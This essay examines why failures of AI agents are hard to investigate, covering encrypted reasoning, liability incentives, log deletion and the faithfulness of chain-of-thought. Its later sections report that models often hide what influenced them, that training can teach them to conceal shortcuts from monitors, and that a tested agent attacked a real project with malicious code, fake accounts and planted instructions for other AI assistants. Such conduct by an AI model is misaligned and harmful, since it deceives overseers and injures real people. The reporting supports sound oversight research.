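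Sometimes the API returns no summary at all. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an apparent OpenAI employee confirmed that the older o3 model could omit its summary, particularly when a request included tools, the kind of request agents make. OpenAI had already improved the feature for GPT-5 models, so the fault may be gone.

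A newer Anthropic feature could help. Several recent Claude models can write a short update before a tool call, saying what they just found and what they are about to do. An update reading "Found two vehicles, cancelling the policy" would show that the model saw both cars. But this feature also returns no readable text by default, and the model may skip any update. It writes fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where an investigator would need them most.

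The vendor could also try to rerun the case. Ideally, it would restart from just before the cancellation, with the March note about leaving deleted, and see whether the model still ended the policy. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic's service accepts saved reasoning only together with the exact system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If the vendor deletes the note, the service returns an error unless the vendor chooses to continue without the saved reasoning. The vendor can always start again from the customer's first message, but the model will then reason afresh and may well remove one car correctly, which would not explain why it ended the policy the first time.

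Saved reasoning from Fable 5.2 and three other recent models also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. If the vendor gave its complete log to the cyclist's expert and she tried to resume the run from her own account, the service would drop the reasoning and continue without an error message. Anthropic has decent reasons for this rule, which limits what a leaked transcript can expose and stops distillers from using the reasoning they collected in a new account after a ban. But the expert would need the vendor's cooperation, and possibly Anthropic's, to use the encrypted text.

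This is commercial opacity in its clearest form, because the reasoning exists and the developer is able to decrypt it.

### Safety, privacy and monitoring

Developers give other reasons for hiding reasoning, and some are good ones.

The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both argue, on security grounds, that a copied model may keep the original's abilities but lose its safeguards. A developer can train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a rival that copies the model's coding skill doesn't have to copy the refusals. This concern is serious but hard to separate from the commercial one, because the same encryption that protects the public from an unsafe copy also protects the developer from a cheap competitor, and a developer that cared only about money would probably do much the same thing.

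The second argument for hiding raw reasoning is about what it contains. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought", meaning text it had not trained to follow its rules on acceptable content. Zhang and colleagues point out that reasoning can also repeat private information or parts of a confidential system prompt. In the insurance case, it might quote both the customer's file and the vendor's instructions. Amazon resells Claude through its cloud service, AWS. For cases where Anthropic's safety systems have hidden a passage, AWS's *Thinking encryption* suggests telling users that some reasoning "has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons".

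But this is a reason to keep raw reasoning off the customer's screen, not out of a vendor's logs. OpenAI lets programmers have the raw text from gpt-oss, but its guide advises against showing that text to end users. If the content were too dangerous for vendors to hold, OpenAI would have to withhold it there as well. The difference with gpt-oss is that OpenAI has already given away the whole model, so hiding its reasoning would protect very little. Anthropic was likewise willing to discuss full access to Claude 4 reasoning through its sales team, so the text was safe enough for a customer the company knew and had a contract with.

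One of the three arguments for hiding reasoning is that it protects monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of defence. The developer checks what an agent writes while it works for signs that it is about to misbehave. This works only if the text shows the reasoning behind the agent's actions. If every customer could read the raw text, the developer would be under pressure to train the model to sound polite and sensible, and the model might learn to leave harmful plans out of the text while still acting on them.

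That is a strong case against publishing reasoning by default, but a weaker one against letting an investigator read one trace in confidence after someone has been hurt, because occasional access creates much less pressure to tidy the text. Some pressure would remain, because a developer that expected to see its model's reasoning in court might start to care how it read. Outside access is possible. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the reasoning of OpenAI's agents after a break-in in July 2026, although it could quote that reasoning only within limits.

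Together, these arguments justify keeping raw reasoning from the public. They are much weaker at explaining why a paying vendor can't keep a readable copy for investigations. Fear of distillation is the explanation for that restriction that best fits the evidence.

### Companies that publish their prompts

System prompts are a different case, because they are much shorter and some developers publish them. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with dated versions for each model. Rivals can read and copy them, a risk Anthropic evidently accepts. A good prompt improves a general chatbot, but most of the chatbot's value comes from the model.

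For a vendor like the one in the insurance case, the prompt and the scaffolding may be most of what it has to sell. OpenEvidence, the medical AI company, was in roughly that position when it sued a rival for trying to extract its prompt. Anthropic's example is therefore weak evidence of what such a vendor could publish without hurting its business. Anthropic's published prompts also don't cover agents that other companies build through its API, since those companies write their own. In 2025 the published prompts left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which someone investigating an agent would particularly want.

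xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts under pressure. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X, the social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI traced the fault to an update that had been live for about 16 hours, and it quoted some of the instructions responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

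xAI made those disclosures even though a competitor could learn something from them, presumably because staying silent would have hurt it more. Millions of people could see Grok's posts, and journalists kept asking about them. One wrongly cancelled car policy doesn't create that kind of pressure. The May incident also shows a limit of publishing prompts. If an employee can change the live prompt without permission, the copy on GitHub may not match what the model received on a given day, and only xAI's internal records can show whether it did.

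### What companies disclose when nobody makes them

Two academic projects measure voluntary disclosure more systematically. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how the finished model is used. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on those that didn't. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop somewhat overstates the change, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI.

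IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM's score shows that a large commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM has less to protect because it gives away its main models and isn't competing to have the most capable one. xAI scored this low despite publishing Grok's prompts, which suggests that a company's openness about one kind of record doesn't reliably predict its openness about others.

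The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, records 45 items of information on each of 30 finished agents, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

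Neither index can show why a company withheld information. Some safety results may be missing because the company never tested its agent. But the Transparency Index hints at companies' incentives. All five Frontier Model Forum members it scored ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

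## How fear of liability shapes what is written, kept and released

Even without competitors, companies would have a reason to keep quiet, because they can lose a lawsuit over what a log shows. Suppose the vendor in the insurance case investigates the cancelled policy and finds that its agent often treats "I sold the car" as a request to end all cover. Twenty customers have lost their insurance this way and then had accidents. The vendor can tell the people affected, or it can say nothing and respond only to those who sue.

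### What the vendor stands to lose

Looking only at money, the vendor gains by disclosing when

**B + qS > C + n(p1 − p0)L**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | Goodwill the vendor earns by being open |
| q | Chance that someone punishes it for withholding |
| S | Size of that punishment |
| C | Competitive cost, such as a rival learning from the log |
| n | Number of similar claims |
| p1 | Chance of losing each claim if it discloses |
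| p0 | Chance of losing each claim if it stays silent |
| L | Loss on each claim it loses |

In an invented example, each lost claim costs the vendor $2 million. Without the log, an injured person has a 10 percent chance of winning, because he can prove that the agent cancelled the policy but not that the vendor was at fault. The log raises his chance to 40 percent. Over twenty claims, the vendor expects to pay $4 million if it withholds the log and $16 million if it releases it, so disclosure adds $12 million in expected liability.

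Goodwill is rarely worth that much to a small software company. If regulators catch one case of withholding in twenty, the fine would have to exceed $240 million to outweigh the added liability, even if disclosure had no competitive cost.

The result reverses if courts presume fault from silence. If p0 rises to 0.5 while p1 stays at 0.4, the vendor expects to pay $20 million by staying silent, so disclosure saves it $4 million. Raising p0 is therefore a much easier way to get the log released than raising S. The EU's new presumption of defect does roughly this when a company refuses to produce evidence. The jury's verdict against Tesla in *Benavides* may also have slightly raised other companies' estimates of p0.

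The number of claims matters as much as the odds. Disclosure would add only $600,000 to the vendor's expected liability if there were a single claim, and the vendor might decide that honesty was worth the price, but with two hundred claims it would add $120 million. So the vendor has most reason to hide a fault when the fault has hurt many people. The largest developers already face many claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought complaints against the company in one week of October 2026. The eight states sued separately, but they shared the same outside lawyers and large parts of their complaints were identical, so a damaging record that came out in one of their cases would quickly reach the others.

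The formula also predicts that vendors will sometimes disclose logs. If the log shows that the customer plainly asked to end her policy, p1 is lower than p0 and the vendor will want to release the log.

### Why silence doesn't give the vendor away

Withholding logs ought to backfire on a company with something to hide, because if companies release logs that reflect well on them, a judge should suspect the companies that don't release theirs. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out this argument in 1981 for a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them.

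Their result, which economists call unravelling, can be illustrated with five vendors that each face one claim for $2 million. A judge who read the vendors' logs would put the claimants' chances of winning at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If every vendor stays silent, the judge can only assume the average, 50 percent, so the vendors at 10 and 30 percent gain by showing their logs. The remaining three average 70 percent, so the vendor at 50 shows its log too. That raises the average to 80, and the vendor at 70 shows its log. The judge can then infer that the only vendor still silent, at 90 percent, has the worst log.

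This works only if disclosure doesn't hurt the vendor and the judge knows that every vendor has a log. Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), which is about what managers choose to tell investors. If publishing a fact would hurt the company, perhaps because competitors would use it, a manager will also withhold news that is only moderately bad or even fairly good. Investors can't tell which kind they are missing, so they don't assume the worst. Ronald Dye dropped the second assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If investors aren't sure that the manager has any news, a manager can hide bad news by staying silent, because investors may think there is nothing to report.

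The table shows what happens to the five vendors in each case. In the second row, disclosure costs $500,000, or 25 percentage points on a $2 million claim. In the third row, disclosure is free, but five more vendors, whose chances average 50 percent, never kept a log.

| Situation | Vendors that disclose | Vendors that stay silent | What the judge should assume about a silent vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
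| Free disclosure, everyone has a log | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 90 | 90% |
| Disclosure costs $500,000 | 10, 30 | 50, 70, 90 | 70% |
| Some vendors have no log | 10, 30, 50 | 70, 90 and the five without logs | About 59% |

Both complications apply to AI agents. Competition makes disclosure expensive, as the developers show by encrypting their models' reasoning. Outsiders also can't easily find out what a vendor recorded, or whether the developer kept a copy. The cyclist can't infer anything from the vendor's silence until he knows that a vendor was involved.

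US law weakens the inference further, because courts generally don't let jurors draw a negative conclusion from a company's decision to keep its conversations with its lawyers private. Given Dye's result, the obvious strategy for a company with bad news is to make sure it has no record.

### Findings that nobody writes down

The vendor still needs to find out what its agent did wrong, if only to stop it from happening again. An engineer who investigates might write in a memo that a confirmation check never ran and that a colleague had reported the problem in March. A claimant's lawyer would want that memo. But if the vendor's own lawyer commissioned it, the vendor may be able to withhold it under privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from disclosure.

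Privilege doesn't cover the decision trace. The software made that record in the ordinary course of business, and the vendor can't make it privileged by sending a copy to its lawyer. But the vendor can protect its analysis of which entries matter, what caused them and who knew about them.

The best evidence on how lawyers use this rule comes from research on cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. The three approached every law firm that appeared on more than two insurers' lists of approved lawyers, along with others known for this work. One of them took notes during each call, because recording would have scared some people off. They later sent all the participants a summary of the findings to check.

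None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report. About half told investigators, as standard practice, not to write one. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer explained that claimants fight hard to get a report, so it is much easier to tell them there isn't one.

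When lawyers did want a report, they edited it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered two or three days of argument over whether he could write that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes three, the other six become evidence of negligence after the next attack.

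Lawyers were also more likely to order a report when the client had done well. One lawyer would commission a full report when the attack had affected nobody, since there was then no risk of an outsider seeing it. A judge who knew this might treat a missing report as a bad sign. But so many lawyers routinely avoid reports that careful companies often don't have one either, which is the situation Dye described.

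Courts have made the problem worse while trying to help claimants. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. In a similar case the following year, the law firm Clark Hill lost its claim to privilege even though its outside lawyers had directed the investigation. The court found that Clark Hill had hired the investigator for cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice (Alston & Bird, 2021). These rulings helped the people suing, but lawyers responded by putting less in writing. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about three-quarters of his investigations had produced a written report before the *Capital One* decision, and at least three-quarters now did not.

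This also harms the hacked companies. Their technical staff have to remember advice given over the phone, and investigators compared the process to a game of "telephone" because lawyers garbled the details. To strengthen the claim to privilege, some lawyers hire an investigator who has never worked with the client and must learn its systems during an emergency. Many lawyers refuse to give any written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. One lawyer in the study disapproved, saying that if he were a judge, a missing report would look to him like "a transparent effort to hide information from plaintiffs".

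Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't measure how common these habits are or prove what causes them. They also didn't speak to companies' in-house lawyers. But the evidence on motive is strong, because the lawyers they did interview described their own reasons, which weren't flattering.

An AI vendor may have more to fear than a hacked company, which can blame the hacker, because the vendor's own product did the damage. Under US evidence rules, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to the agent to prove the vendor was at fault, but many courts don't extend that protection to the memo that recommended the repair. The vendor could therefore add a confirmation step to its software without telling anyone why, and an investigator would find no explanation of the original fault. That gap would then be treated as technical opacity, although it resulted from a lawyer's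 advice.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping companies' internal investigations confidential, whether or not a lawyer led them, so that staff could write freely. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. For an AI agent, that might mean handing over the trace while keeping the engineers' discussion of it private.

### Deleting the log on schedule

A company that deletes its logs after 30 days never has to decide whether to release them. It may have innocent reasons for the schedule, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise.

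In the US, the duty to preserve evidence requires a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even if its usual schedule would delete them. Before then, it may generally delete records unless another law requires it to keep them.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a federal judge can do when a company loses electronic records, such as logs, that it should have kept. The judge asks whether the company took reasonable steps to keep them and whether the other side can get the same information elsewhere. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the missing records. The judge may impose more severe sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, only if the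 company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

In the formula, p0 rises a little if a company deletes its logs carelessly, and could rise to 1 if the company is found to have deleted them on purpose. But intent is hard to prove when the deletion was automatic.

The insurer can foresee a dispute as soon as the customer complains. But if it doesn't pass the complaint on, the developer has no reason to expect a lawsuit and deletes its copy of the records 30 days after the cancellation. When the cyclist's lawyer writes to the developer on day 45, she is too late, and the developer has probably done nothing wrong. A letter on day 20 asking the developer to keep the records would have put the cyclist in a far better position, but her lawyer could only have sent it if she knew which developer to write to.

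Courts can also suspend a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, the judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT logs. According to Terms.Law's *OpenAI Court Case* (2025), the order covered free users and Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. OpenAI had to keep even the conversations that users had asked it to delete, which is a drawback of preserving evidence for a lawsuit those users weren't part of.

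The same case gave AI companies a reason to keep less in future. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, an article for companies' lawyers, says that tens of billions of preserved logs made the later fight over disclosure possible. In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected works. Such logs help claimants because they show how a product behaved before the company fixed it. The vendor's logs from before it added a confirmation step would help the twenty customers in the same way.

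### Paying for silence

If the log survives and the cyclist sues, the vendor can still keep it from everyone else through a confidential settlement. The cyclist accepts a payment, drops the case and promises not to discuss some or all of it.

The formula shows how much that promise could be worth to the vendor. Suppose a public trial would reveal the log to the other nineteen claimants and raise each one's chance of winning from 10 to 40 percent. Keeping the log out of court would then save the vendor an expected 19 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $11.4 million. The vendor could pay the cyclist several times his full $2 million and still save money. He probably won't get that much, because he doesn't know about the other claimants. If he does get a good offer, his lawyer will very likely advise him to accept it, because the lawyer has a duty to consider his interests rather than those of strangers.

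In a rare study of such agreements, *Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements by a Large Academic Health Care System* (2015), William Sage, Joseph Jablonski and Eric Thomas examined malpractice settlements from the University of Texas's hospitals. Nearly nine in ten settlements contained a secrecy clause. All of those clauses covered the terms of the settlement, almost half covered the facts of the claim, and about a quarter barred the patient from reporting the matter to regulators.

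AI companies have begun settling cases too. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers. The filings did not give the terms. A few places restrict such secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from enforcing an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", but it is unclear whether an agent that wrongly cancels insurance would qualify.

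Arbitration can keep a dispute private from the beginning. Many standard contracts require customers to take claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is normally closed, each side has fewer chances to demand the other's records, and the decision may never become public. Courts don't always enforce these clauses. When ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, a federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

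An arbitration clause could bind the customer in the insurance case, if she accepted one when she bought her policy. The cyclist never signed anything, so he can probably go to court, and the vendor would have to pay him if it wanted him to keep quiet.

### Two deaths and two sets of chats

OpenAI appeared to have handled requests for the records of two people who had died very differently. Both cases involve ChatGPT as a chatbot rather than an agent, but the company holds conversations with either in much the same way.

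Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI in August. In its answer that November, OpenAI wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said it had given the court the transcripts under seal because the parents' complaint had quoted only parts of them.

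Suzanne Adams, who was 83, never used ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted hours of video showing his conversations with the chatbot, in which it agreed that his mother was spying on him. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, so the private chats would be important evidence. Adams' estate sued in December, alleging that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. According to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement (Dataconomy, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*, 2025).

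OpenAI's answer in *Raine* and the Adams complaint came about two weeks apart. The contrast is what the formula predicts from a company that releases a record only when it expects the record to help. Jay Edelson, who represents both the estate and Raine's parents, clearly expected the Soelberg logs to hurt OpenAI. He told Courthouse News that they "promise to document that pattern in detail", meaning a pattern of ChatGPT turning users against the people around them (*Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

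Concern for users' privacy could also explain the difference. Raine's parents already had their son's chats and had made some of them public, so OpenAI revealed little to them by using the rest. Adams' estate was asking for someone else's conversations. Soelberg's estate has a different administrator, who brought her own suit against OpenAI in federal court. A company that cared only about its users' privacy might have refused the Adams request until a judge ordered otherwise or Soelberg's estate agreed. We can't tell from these two cases which motive mattered more. Either way, OpenAI could read all the chats before deciding what to argue, while the Adams estate had to draft its complaint from what Soelberg had posted online.

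In February 2026, the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) listed both cases among several product liability suits over ChatGPT. In April, a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case run alongside the state one, Courthouse News reported.

### How far the privacy argument goes

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a developer that gave their conversations to anyone with a grievance would deserve to lose their trust. The customer in the insurance case might also want her messages to the agent kept private, particularly if she mentioned why she had needed to sell the car. Privacy is a good reason to refuse an informal request for records, but courts have been much less willing to accept it as a reason for refusing their orders.

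In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million ChatGPT logs, arguing that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The judge ordered OpenAI to produce the logs and refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she held OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk when the company would remove identifying details and a protective order would restrict access. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names is harder in an injury case, where the claimant needs one particular person's chats.

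In a criminal case over a defendant's conversations with Claude, a New York judge cited an earlier ruling that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in chats they voluntarily share with a company that keeps them, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That reasoning seems too broad for an injury case. The customer had little choice about using the insurer's agent and may not have known that a developer was storing her words.

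The ruling closest to the cyclist's position came in April 2026. A woman in California said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. In the *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI block his account, preserve his complete chat logs and give them to her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to provide copies to her legal team by 17 April. Like the Adams estate, she was a third party asking for another person's conversations, and she got them roughly a week after suing. Unlike the cyclist, though, she could say that she was in immediate danger.

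In December 2026 a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of a mass shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed. The shooter, who was 18, had killed eight people in February in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting the police, and survivors, families and the provincial government sued the company. To justify the sealing, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, although the province itself opposed the sealing, and a US statute on stored communications, which it failed to show applied to ChatGPT. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate", partly because journalists had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the release of the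 logs on 8 December, with narrow redactions and with the passages on weapons and explosives withheld.

These rulings suggest that privacy should usually affect how chats are disclosed, such as who reads them and which passages they can see. The rulings don't help someone who gives up after the company first refuses to hand over the chats.

### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

The $12 million figure depends on the assumption that disclosure makes a company more likely to lose and changes nothing else. Hospitals have tested that assumption. For decades, lawyers told doctors to say as little as possible after a mistake. But in 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients when its own review found that poor care had injured them, apologising and offering compensation. If the review found that the care had been reasonable, the health system explained why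 and defended the case.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, compares claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The hospitals resolved claims faster, and their spending on compensation and on lawyers fell by more than half.

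Michigan's openness may not have caused all of this. Malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study, which had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old policy. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) later used comparison hospitals to study similar programmes in Massachusetts. It found improvements at some hospitals, little change at others, and no sign that openness had made liability worse at any of them.

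Those results surprised some experts. In *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007), David Studdert and colleagues had modelled routine disclosure across the US and concluded that it would almost certainly increase claims. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, often because they don't realise that anyone made a mistake, so telling them should lead more of them to claim. But in Michigan, the offer that came with disclosure seems to have mattered more. An apology without an offer may even backfire. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found that state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence increased the risk of a lawsuit for doctors who don't perform surgery.

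The formula needs a small correction because disclosure can change the number of claims (n) and the cost of each one (L), as well as the chance of losing (p). If 0 marks the figures under silence and 1 the figures under disclosure, the added liability is n1p1L1 − n0p0L0. Michigan's hospitals may well have become more likely to lose any claim that reached a jury, but they saved money because fewer people sued and the claims cost less to resolve.

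An AI vendor can't count on the same result. Michigan's system employed its doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could investigate, admit fault and pay without asking anyone else. In the insurance case, the vendor, the insurer and the developer would first have to agree on who was to blame. Michigan also didn't publish its internal reviews, which state law keeps confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues want similar confidentiality for reviews of cyberattacks.

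The biggest difference is that a surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient, whereas the agent's fault has already affected twenty customers. If the vendor stays silent, it expects each claim to cost it $200,000. A claimant who has read the log can expect $800,000 from a trial. Unless goodwill and lower legal fees make up some of the difference, showing claimants the log saves the vendor money only if they settle, on average, for about a quarter of what their cases are worth. Some might accept that to avoid years in court, but the vendor would have to show them the log before finding out how many would.

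## What could not be explained even with full access

Suppose the vendor, the insurer and the developer all open their files, and the cyclist's expert gets everything they hold. She still has to tell him why the agent cancelled the policy, and "why" covers four questions:

1. What did the agent do?
2. What information did it have at the time?
3. What reasons did it write down?
4. What computation inside the model produced the action?

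The tool calls show what the agent did. If the log contains a cancellation request with the customer's policy number and a timestamp, anyone can read it without knowing how language models work. It is almost as easy to establish what information the agent had, if the vendor saved the assembled input. But the expert can't tell from the input whether the second car affected what the model did.

The written reasons are easy to read but hard to trust, and researchers can so far read only fragments of the computation.

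### Do models write down their real reasons?

Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. They often test this by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

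In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models would acknowledge the hints they used to answer questions. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of an honest one. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in training for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

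Other tests have given higher figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models were much more likely to disclose what had influenced their answers. Young then repeated the six-hint test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs.

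| Test | Model | How often it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

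These figures are rough, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in one test and 59 percent in another. Young found that changing how acknowledgements are identified could shift the result by about 13 percentage points on identical text. An expert in court therefore couldn't honestly give a single number for how far to trust a chain of thought.

Using a simple keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. If agents behave similarly, the reply the insurance customer sees in her chat is less likely to reveal what influenced it than the chain of thought the developer withholds.

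Training can make a chain of thought less revealing. Models sometimes take shortcuts, which are tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and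 Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The cyclist's expert would therefore want to know whether the developer had ever trained its model this way, even by mistake. Google discovered that it had done so by accident and published the finding. At another company, the answer could be in training records that the expert might never see. Without that answer, she can't judge how much to trust the reasoning.

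The newest models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An attack with the reasoning on file

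Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from the work agents do. The closest evidence on agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but AISI had left the model's internet access on. In one run, the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants.

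In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. This suggests a simple explanation, that the agent mistakenly believed they weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation with access to the full chain of thought. If the agent was simply mistaken, evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped the attack.

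They went back to the moment before the agent submitted the malicious code and had the software summarize the run so far, as it routinely does in long tasks. They added facts to the summary suggesting that the maintainer was real, then let the agent continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four added facts, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with sixteen added facts, it still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

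So the reason in the transcript was a poor guide to what the agent would do. The other models tested had related problems. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs in which it attacked contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, an investigator would find no record of how the agent viewed the harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Checking this would take detailed information about the training process, and they left it outside their investigation. They had far more access than someone harmed by an AI agent is likely to get, but the check still depended on records that a developer holds.

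### What researchers can read inside a model

If the written reasons are unreliable, an expert might try to examine the computation directly. A model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then turns them back into words. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent.

If the developer still has the same model and the full text of the run, it can feed the text through again and record the activations just before the cancellation, without the agent having to repeat its mistake. An expert would still have difficulty interpreting them.

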